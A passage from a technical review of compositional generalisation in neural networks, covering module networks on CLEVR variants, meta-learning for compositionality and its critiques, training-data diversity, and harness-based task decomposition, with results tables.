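| How many things are cubes, or balls the same size as the cylinder? | 75.2% | 69.5% | 44.8% | 64.9% | 91.5% |
| The same, with "things left of the cube" | 70.4% | 50.4% | 47.9% | 47.4% | 88.6% |
| What colour is the thing left of the cube and the same size as the ball? | 63.7% | 33.3% | 64.9% | 32.5% | 86.3% |
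| Average | 73.8% | 77.2% | 73.8% | 75.6% | 94.4% |

On the most similar ordinary CLEVR questions, all of these systems scored about 90% or more, and NS-VQA scored 100%. NS-VQA's functions can't introduce errors and the pictures were familiar, so its lower scores on the new combinations must come from the network that translates questions into programs. That network handled comparisons well but often failed on "and" and "or". Results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points on one of the "or" tests.

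The tensor modules did badly, averaging no better than MAC. They were given correct programs, so this is a serious problem for the original argument for module networks. A module for "the same size as" had learned to work with the modules that usually come before and after it in CLEVR, and much of what it had learned was useless in a new position.

Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that modules pass each other too much information when their outputs are blocks of grids (tensors). Their "vector" modules instead output a short list of numbers, the largest value of each feature anywhere in the picture. Each vector module also receives the picture and shares most of its weights with the others. Tensor modules did worse even when they received the picture or shared weights, so the short list seems to be the main reason for the improvement.

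The short list is harder to interpret because a person can't view it as a heatmap. Mascharka and colleagues' single attention masks also restrict what modules can pass on, and people can read them, but the CLOSURE study did not include them.

### Repairing the losses with a few examples

Bahdanau and colleagues then added 36 examples of each new question type to the training data, 252 in all. With correct programs for these examples, NS-VQA scored 100% on all seven tests. Without the programs, it had to find them by reinforcement learning, and it still scored at least 99.5% on six tests but only 51.2% on the "and" questions. The program generator assigned such a low probability to the correct program for those questions that the search never tried it.

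MAC doesn't need to find a program, so ordinary training always improved it. Its score on the "and" questions rose from 63.7% to 93.0%, but it reached only 80.7% and 83.3% on the two comparison tests. A program-based system can gain much more from a few examples than a monolithic one, but only if someone supplies the programs or the search happens to find them.

### How many modules, and where

D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, asked how finely to divide a network. They supplied correct programs throughout and varied the division at three stages: the image encoder, which turns pixels into features; the modules in the middle; and the classifier that gives the answer. Each stage could have one network for everything, one for each group of related jobs (such as all the colours) or one for each job (such as "red").

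They tested these designs on pictures of handwritten digits that vary in colour, size and brightness. The digits and attributes make 450 combinations, and the networks saw only some of them in training. All the designs were close to 100% accurate on familiar combinations. On new ones, the designs with a separate image encoder for each group did best and a single network at every stage did worst, with gaps of up to about 15 percentage points. Dividing only the classifier didn't help, and neither did using ten times as many training images, but training on a greater variety of combinations did.

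D'Amario and colleagues then gave the vector modules a separate image encoder for each group and tested them on CLEVR-CoGenT, which swaps the colours of cubes and cylinders, and on CLOSURE:

| Test | One image encoder | An encoder for each group |
|---|---|---|
| CoGenT, familiar colours | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| CoGenT, swapped colours | 73.2% | 77.3% |
| CoGenT, swapped colours, questions that ask for a shape | 40% | 52% |
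| CLOSURE, simpler "or" questions | 91.5% | 70.3% |
| CLOSURE, "and" questions | 86.3% | 65.8% |

The same finer division that helped with new pictures lowered accuracy on all seven CLOSURE tests, where the programs were new. D'Amario and colleagues suggest that with more separate parts, the network assembled for a new program can differ more from any network assembled during training. They call this experiment a pilot, so the explanation is tentative, but the losses are large enough to leave little doubt that finer division can lower accuracy.

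The improvement on swapped colours is also small compared with the remaining errors. An encoder that handles only shapes can still rely on colour to recognise them, as NS-VQA's shape network did until Yi and colleagues gave it greyscale images.

Module networks didn't consistently outperform monolithic ones on CoGenT. When D'Amario and colleagues tested on swapped colours, FiLM scored higher than the module network with vector modules and one encoder on 11 of the 13 question types, sometimes only slightly, even though the module network had the correct programs. With grouped encoders, the module network scored higher than FiLM on ten types. *NeSyCoCo* (2024) reports a clearer advantage for neuro-symbolic systems, which did better than end-to-end networks on CoGenT's new combinations and slightly worse on familiar ones.

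Even the tree's success on SQOOP depended partly on the extra characters in the pictures. When D'Amario and colleagues reduced each picture to the two characters in the question, so that each character appeared with only one other in training, the tree's accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 84% and 88.5%. It still did better than FiLM (77%) and MAC (66%), but unlike the tree, those networks didn't have the program.

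### Comparisons with large vision-language models

Almost any combination may have appeared in a large model's training data, so recent comparisons vary something else, such as the number of objects in a picture. The strongest result in favour of built-in structure comes from Chen and colleagues, who fine-tuned a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters on pictures with three objects or three-digit numbers, then tested it on pictures with more objects or longer numbers. In their own system, the model only names the objects, and a logic circuit does the remaining computation.

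| Task | System | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers (by digits in each) | Model fine-tuned on answers | 79.7% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| | Model and circuit | 54.6% | 57.8% | 52.1% |
| | Model fine-tuned on naming, and circuit | 86.5% | 68.3% | 53.1% |
| Do all objects of the same shape have the same colour? (by objects) | Model fine-tuned on answers | 100.0% | 64.3% | 57.8% |
| | Model and circuit | 96.0% | 90.0% | 92.2% |
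| | Model fine-tuned on naming, and circuit | 100.0% | 99.2% | 97.4% |

The fine-tuned model's prompt stated the rule in words, but training on answers didn't teach the model to apply it to more objects. Training on naming generalised much better. However, the researchers compiled the correct rule into the circuit, so the result shows that having the right program helps but doesn't test whether a model can find it. Larger models may also do better at the task without a circuit.

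There is also good evidence that built-in modules can hurt. NePTune's programs made Qwen2-VL worse on CLEVR, and *Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found a more general drop in accuracy when a scene is taken apart. The researchers split each photograph into layers, one per object and one for the background, and gave models all the layers instead of the picture. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 44.3% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 69.3% to 64.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. Models could also do worse than with the complete scene when they saw only the layers that people had judged sufficient. A program that crops one object and asks a model about it may lose information in the same way, although these questions didn't test new combinations.

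A network without modules can also handle new sequences of steps if it learns from the intermediate results. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply functions that replaced every letter in a string according to a random table. Transformers trained only on final outputs got 0% on new sequences, even those of two functions. Transformers trained to write out every intermediate string were almost perfect on new sequences of the same length.

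The same experiment shows how a test can make a network look better than it is. When Pruthi and colleagues added a function that does nothing, transformers trained only on final outputs became almost perfect too. The training data excluded "replace, do nothing, replace" but could include "replace, replace, do nothing", which has the same effect. To test new combinations properly, a designer has to check that no training sequence gives the same outputs as the test sequence.

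### When structure helps

Together, these experiments support the fairly narrow rule that a modular design helps with a new combination if the system has the right program for it and each module receives the kind of input it learned to handle in training. The chain and the tensor modules did not meet the second condition. Neither did Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step transformers, which got worse the more often functions appeared in unfamiliar positions.

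*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes the ideal case in a toy example, where networks learned a bell-shaped function of two numbers. The function can be computed by squaring each number separately and then combining the results. A network with a separate block for each number learned the squares and worked on inputs outside the training range, where fully connected networks made sizeable errors. But the designer had to know that the function divides in this way.

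*Grounding vs. Compositionality* (2026) reports that neuro-symbolic systems need to connect their symbols to the right things in the picture, but that this alone doesn't make them generalise to new combinations. Varied training can help modular networks, as it helps ordinary ones. In *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, Ruis and Lake (2022) separated perception from navigation in gSCAN and added generated training examples. Their network improved exact-match accuracy by 70% and 40% on two tests where earlier systems had made no progress, but they still found systematic generalisation very difficult.

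It is often easy to measure how much wrong programs lower a system's score. On visual puzzles in which the system completes a pattern of CLEVR objects, Kamali and Kordjamshidi report that InternVL2.5 scored 47% alone, 80% with programs from a language model and 99% with correct programs. *NeSyCoCo*, which trained its concepts on CLEVR, scored 74% with predicted programs and 100% with correct ones.

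A developer can run the same comparison on a few dozen new questions. If correct programs fix most of the mistakes, the program writer needs more examples, and CLOSURE suggests that a small number may be enough. If the mistakes remain, the developer has to change the modules or restrict what they pass to each other.

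## Training ordinary networks to behave systematically

Module networks work only if someone chooses the right parts and connects them well. Another line of work uses an ordinary transformer, which has no named parts, and changes the tasks it is trained on. Researchers hope the transformer will learn to combine familiar pieces because its training rewards little else. The designer doesn't have to list the operations in advance, but this means a person trying to understand the network has no such list to start from.

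### A new language in every episode

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used *meta-learning*, which means training on many small learning problems so that the network gets better at learning new ones. They call their version meta-learning for compositionality, or MLC. Each problem, or *episode*, is a tiny invented language. The network receives some phrases with their translations into coloured circles, and has to translate a new phrase. This is a shortened episode based on the one in their experiment:

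| Example phrase | Translation |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| zup | yellow |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | blue green red green |

Suppose the new phrase is "zup fep kiki lug". The examples never show "zup" next to another word, so it plays the same part as "jump" in SCAN. One can work out the answer in three steps:

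1. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "zup fep" is yellow yellow yellow.
2. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. The last example shows that it applies after the other rules.
3. The answer is therefore blue yellow yellow yellow.

In the next episode, "fep" might be a colour and "dax" a rule, so memorising what the words mean is useless, and the network has to work out their meanings from the examples each time. Lake and Baroni generated 100,000 training episodes, each with four words for colours and three for rules, and excluded the test language from them. Their transformer has only 1.4 million weights. The weights don't change during the test, so anything the network learns about the new language comes from the examples in its input.

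### The comparison with people

Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same test language, with 14 examples and 10 new phrases. They compared these people with the most systematic of ten trained networks, drawing answers at random according to the probabilities that the network assigned:

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer is longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
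| Share of errors that give each word one colour | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors on "kiki" phrases that keep the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network got everything right when it always gave its most probable answer. An identical transformer trained in the usual way, on the 14 examples alone, got nothing right in any of ten runs.

The similarity in errors is less impressive, because Lake and Baroni put the errors into the training data. They replaced the correct answer with a typical human mistake for 20% of the training phrases, to match how often people were wrong. Half of these mistakes were word-by-word translations, and the other half came from applying the rules with their two inputs sometimes swapped. A symbolic program that was given the correct rules and made the same two kinds of mistake predicted people's answers just as well as the network.

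A second experiment gives better evidence for the network as a model of people. Another 29 people guessed the translations of seven phrases without seeing any examples, and 17 of them used one colour per word, in the order of the words. Lake and Baroni trained the network on most people's guesses and tested its predictions of the rest. It did much better than a symbolic program with three built-in preferences, with a log-likelihood of −693 against −1,009 (closer to zero is better). The network could learn habits that nobody had written into the program, but it needed human answers to do so.

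The same method nearly solves some tests in two older benchmarks, SCAN and COGS. Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of words between episodes, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one and LOOK in the next. The error rate fell from 99.27% to 0.22% on SCAN's "jump" test, and from 6.08% to 0.87% on the 18 lexical tests in COGS. The network still got everything wrong on SCAN's length test and the three structural tests in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the phrase is new, but doesn't extend to new kinds of episode.

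MLC does very little to make the network interpretable. A person can see the examples and the answer, but the network does not record anywhere that "fep" means "three times".

### Small changes that break the network

Goodale and Mascarenhas more thoroughly tested the version of the network that had learned only from correct answers, which Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the test language and the examples but generated 100 new phrases, and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 of the phrases right under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

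In the words used above, the network can translate "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep" but often fails when only the first "zup" is changed to "dax". It gave the correct answer, yellow yellow yellow red yellow red, for 46% of the assignments. At Lake's suggestion, Goodale and Mascarenhas also shuffled the order of the examples, which raised this to 64%. If the answer that comes from grouping the words differently also counts as correct, the figures are 70% and 86%.

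Accuracy on this phrase also depended on which colour belonged to the word that the examples show only by itself:

| Colour of that word | Examples in the original order | Examples shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 62.1% | 73.5% |
| Blue | 56.1% | 59.7% |
| Red | 53.8% | 75.8% |
| Purple | 50.3% | 69.0% |
| Pink | 38.5% | 67.4% |
| Yellow | 16.1% | 41.4% |

The colours are interchangeable in this task, so a system that had learned the rules would score the same in every row.

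Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the rule. In training, rules had produced between two and eight circles. The network couldn't learn a rule that repeats a colour nine times, or one that leaves it unchanged. It couldn't even copy the translation of such a phrase from the examples it was given. When they retrained the network without any rules of length four, it couldn't reliably learn "repeat four times", although it had been trained on rules of lengths three and five.

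Some of these failures count against the method more than others. Lake and Baroni had already said that the network wouldn't handle episodes unlike those in training, such as a rule with nine repetitions. The failure with four repetitions, which training left out, is worse because four lies between familiar cases. The colour results are the most damaging, since every word, colour and rule in them was of a kind the network had practised. Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't test people on the new phrases. They strongly suspect that people would do better, which seems right, but testing this would be cheap.

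### Whether good behaviour would be enough

Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that perfect scores would not have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, which was to explain why minds are always systematic. A transformer that behaves systematically would itself need explaining, since nothing in its design requires it to be systematic. Lake and Baroni's human participants also managed the task without first practising on 100,000 languages.

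The best reply, I think, would be that the training supplies the explanation.

A network that memorises whole phrases fails when every episode changes what the words mean, so training favours networks that work out each word's meaning and reuse it. That would explain why a network that can translate "dax kiki lug" can usually translate "lug kiki dax" too. Symbolic systems also need an extra assumption, though it concerns simplicity rather than training. Goodale and Mascarenhas describe a symbolic system in which "Ann" may only come first, but they set it aside because its rules are more complicated.

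The way researchers study people can also support this reply. Russin and colleagues point out that cognitive scientists infer that people have compositional mechanisms from how they handle new sentences. It would be odd to accept this inference for people and reject it outright for networks. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that meta-trained networks handled new combinations of colours and animals. The networks also resembled people in more than their correct answers, because both did better when related examples came in blocks than when the examples were mixed.

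This reply weakens the philosophical objection, but it depends on the training working. The results for yellow show that it worked only partly, so the experiments weaken Lake and Baroni's claim more than the argument about explanation does. Even complete success would explain why the network combines words correctly, but not how.

### The same training on shapes

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied MLC to puzzles on a 10-by-10 grid. In each episode, an object's shape, its colour and the presence of a certain second object determine how it changes. In one episode, objects of a particular shape rotate clockwise, objects of a particular colour move one cell to the right, and objects next to the second object grow to the left. The network receives six examples with one of these changes and six with two, and must then predict the result for an object to which all three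 apply.

Their network has 5.7 million weights and trained on 82,908 episodes. The test used sets of three transformations that had never occurred together in training. In an easier version, the examples showed all three changes together. These are the percentages of grids with every cell correct:

| Model | Examples show all three changes | Examples show one or two changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
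| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| 8-billion-parameter model trained on similar puzzles | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| The same, trained further on the test's examples | – | 78.2% |
| Small network with MLC | 99.9% | 78.3% |

The small network averaged 86.7% over four different divisions of the data, and reached 88.1% on a dataset with more directions and colours.

The small network had been trained on this exact kind of puzzle tens of thousands of times, while the general models were given it for the first time in their prompts, so the table is not a fair comparison of small and large models. The general models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date. The 8-billion-parameter model is the more useful comparison, because a little training on the examples raised its score from almost zero to the small network's level.

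Mondorf and colleagues also found that the average fell from 86.7% to 75.3% without the examples of single changes, and to 21.0% without the examples of two changes. So the network mostly learned to go from pairs to triples. It was poor at building a triple from three separate changes, which one would expect a person who understood the changes to be able to do.

Sorting the wrong answers by type gives some idea of what went wrong. In more than 30% of its errors, o3-mini applied one change instead of three. When the small network was wrong, it usually drew the wrong shape. But the small network produces the final grid in one go, without showing the object after the rotation and before the move, so a person can't find the step that failed.

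### More varied data and larger networks

Changing the training data can help without any episodes. Moisio and colleagues raised accuracy on a COGS test from 1.7% to 92.4% by adding noun phrases. They call the relevant property *type diversity*, meaning the number of different ways a given type of phrase is built in the training data. "A cat" and "the mice" count as one way of building a noun phrase, and "a cat on a mat" is another.

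They added the extra verbs to SCAN as part of a comparison between words and larger structures. They also varied the number of verb phrases such as "jump opposite left" and the number of commands that rearrange three verb phrases, and held out one item at each level. More variety helped about equally at all three levels, and accuracy on the held-out item reached 60–90%. Earlier studies had found new structures much harder than new words. Moisio and colleagues' results suggest this was largely because the datasets contained hundreds of nouns but only a few kinds of noun phrase.

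More variety can lower accuracy when the amount of data stays the same. With 90 extra verbs, adding 90 kinds of verb phrase lowered accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%, probably because the network saw fewer examples of each. With only 10 extra verbs, the same addition raised accuracy from 3% to 14%.

Wider coverage can also raise scores without any composition, as it did when Pruthi and colleagues added a function that does nothing. The same happened with functions such as sorting a string or keeping only its vowels. Transformers trained only on final answers scored 4% when no test sequence had the same effect as a training sequence, and 70% when all of them did. Pruthi and colleagues also trained Llama 3-8B, a pretrained language model, to predict the output of short programs. It improved substantially when the training set included other programs that did the same job as the test programs,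 and only slightly when it didn't.

There is less evidence on size. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, varied the depth of a small transformer from 1 to 10 layers and saw almost no change in accuracy on new combinations. Pruthi and colleagues saw the same pattern with 12 layers as with 3. However, they cite a paper by Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) titled *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. Large language models differ from these small transformers in their data as well as their size, so their better performance doesn't show which of the two matters. In 2023, GPT-4, a large model trained on a lot of data, scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, according to supplementary results cited by Goodale and Mascarenhas.

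These changes don't make the network easier to read, except in Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step transformers, where a person can check each string the model writes out. Type diversity lets a developer predict from the training data where a network will fail, but it describes only the data.

### Splitting the problem outside the network

If a network handles short problems well, one can split longer problems into short ones. In *least-to-most prompting*, a language model breaks a question into simpler ones, then answers them in order, with the earlier answers in its prompt. For the SCAN command "jump around left twice and walk", it might translate "jump left", then "jump around left", then "jump around left twice", and finally add "walk". The model's weights don't change. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) say that this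 method and similar ones showed that a fixed model can handle longer and harder problems when each call deals with one isolated part.

Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to *harnesses*, the software around a language model that controls what the model reads and carries out its actions. In most harnesses, the prompt grows with every action, so on a long task the model eventually works from a prompt unlike any it was trained on. In a Recursive Language Model (RLM), the long input stays in a file. A main model writes code that cuts up the input, sends the pieces to other model calls and combines the results. For instance, to count the complaints among ten thousand messages, it could have other calls label the messages in small batches and then count the labels in Python. With a hundred thousand messages, the code is the same and every call still gets a small batch.

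Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model only on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In the RLM harness, scores on the short and long versions rose together. The model without a harness often improved faster on the short versions but gained much less on the long ones. Skills also carried over to other subject matter, for example from sorting questions by type to recognising spam, because the main model could reuse its code and leave the new judgement to the other calls.

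On eight harder benchmarks with long inputs, practice on short tasks helped much less:

| System, all based on Qwen3.8-27B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 30.5 |
| In the RLM harness | 46.1 |
| Harness, after reinforcement learning on the short tasks | 48.5 |
| Harness, after reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks | 52.9 |
| Harness, after copying solutions to synthetic tasks (RLM-27B) | 58.5 |

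The harness made the largest difference. The synthetic tasks were not fully independent of the test, because Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 design them after studying separate examples from the same benchmarks. The last two rows therefore show that a model can learn from synthetic imitations a suitable way to split a known kind of task, but not that it can find one for any task.

They then chained four tasks together, so that each answer unlocked the next task. RLM-27B completed 55.2% of the chains when it worked through each one in a single run. It completed 47.2% when told to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness, and 77.5% after training on examples of such handoffs.

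Of the approaches that build no modules into the network, this one shows a reader the most of the computation. The log contains the code that ran, the exact text each call received and what it returned, so each call's result can be checked separately. Zhang and colleagues did this for the tasks that came with correct answers for the parts, and found the calls about as accurate in the test as in training. Training also made more of the work visible. The original model passed something to another call in 43.2% of its runs, while RLM-27B did so in 97.4% and left about a third as many turns to read. As with ViperGPT, a reader can see that a call labelled a message as a complaint but not why.

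### Measuring composition inside the network

An and Du look for composition in the network's internal vectors. If the network really builds "jump twice" from its parts, it should be possible to calculate the vector for "jump twice" from the vector for "jump", and the same calculation should work for "walk twice". Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves structure in this way a *homomorphism*. An and Du measure how far a network falls short of one with the *homomorphism error*:

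HE = E[ d( Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂), Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂) ) ]

Φ(e) is the network's vector for the phrase e, and e₁ ∘ e₂ is the phrase made from the parts e₁ and e₂. ⋆ is a small, separately trained function that predicts the vector for the whole phrase from the vectors for its parts. d is the distance between the predicted vector and the real one, and E is the average over many phrases.

Researchers trained small transformers on a task like SCAN and inserted up to 15 meaningless words into the training commands. As they added more of these words, the error for "twice" and "thrice" grew from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on longer new commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to these results accounts for 73% of the variation in accuracy. The fit is close but covers a narrow range, and the meaningless words could have affected both the error and the accuracy without one causing the other.

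An and Du therefore added the error to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_CE + λ · (average HE over two of the four layers)

L_CE is the ordinary prediction error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduced the homomorphism error, and accuracy on new combinations improved by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.023).

However, they define the target vector for "jump twice" as the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice", and the function that has to predict it receives both of those vectors. If they are (0.2, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.4), the target is (0.5, 0.5), so the function only has to learn to average. It could do this for any network, including one that had memorised every command. The improvement in accuracy may be real, but it is hard to attribute to compositional structure. The idea still seems worth pursuing with a phrase vector that doesn't come directly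 from the inputs, because it would give researchers a number to track inside a network that has no modules.

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked whether networks take a specific intermediate step when answering two-step questions. To answer "When was Barack's wife born?", a network could first retrieve Michelle and then her year of birth. The researchers took transformers whose layers share the same weights, trained them on 40,000 invented facts, and tested them on two-step questions about facts the transformers had seen only individually. At each layer, they translated the internal vector into the word it most resembled and checked whether that word was the intermediate person, as Michelle is in the example.

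In one network, accuracy on new questions rose long after it had mastered the training questions, and the person in the middle appeared in the layers before the answer did. He and colleagues then gave another network extra training questions in which the reserved facts occurred only as the second step. It also reached high accuracy on new questions, but the right person didn't appear in its layers before the correct answers. The two networks would look equally systematic from their scores alone. The second network may have stored the person in a form that this method can't read, but the networks also behaved differently when He and colleagues later taught them 2,000 new facts. The second network memorised the facts but couldn't combine them with old ones. The first could use a new fact straight away as the first step of a question, but not as the second step.
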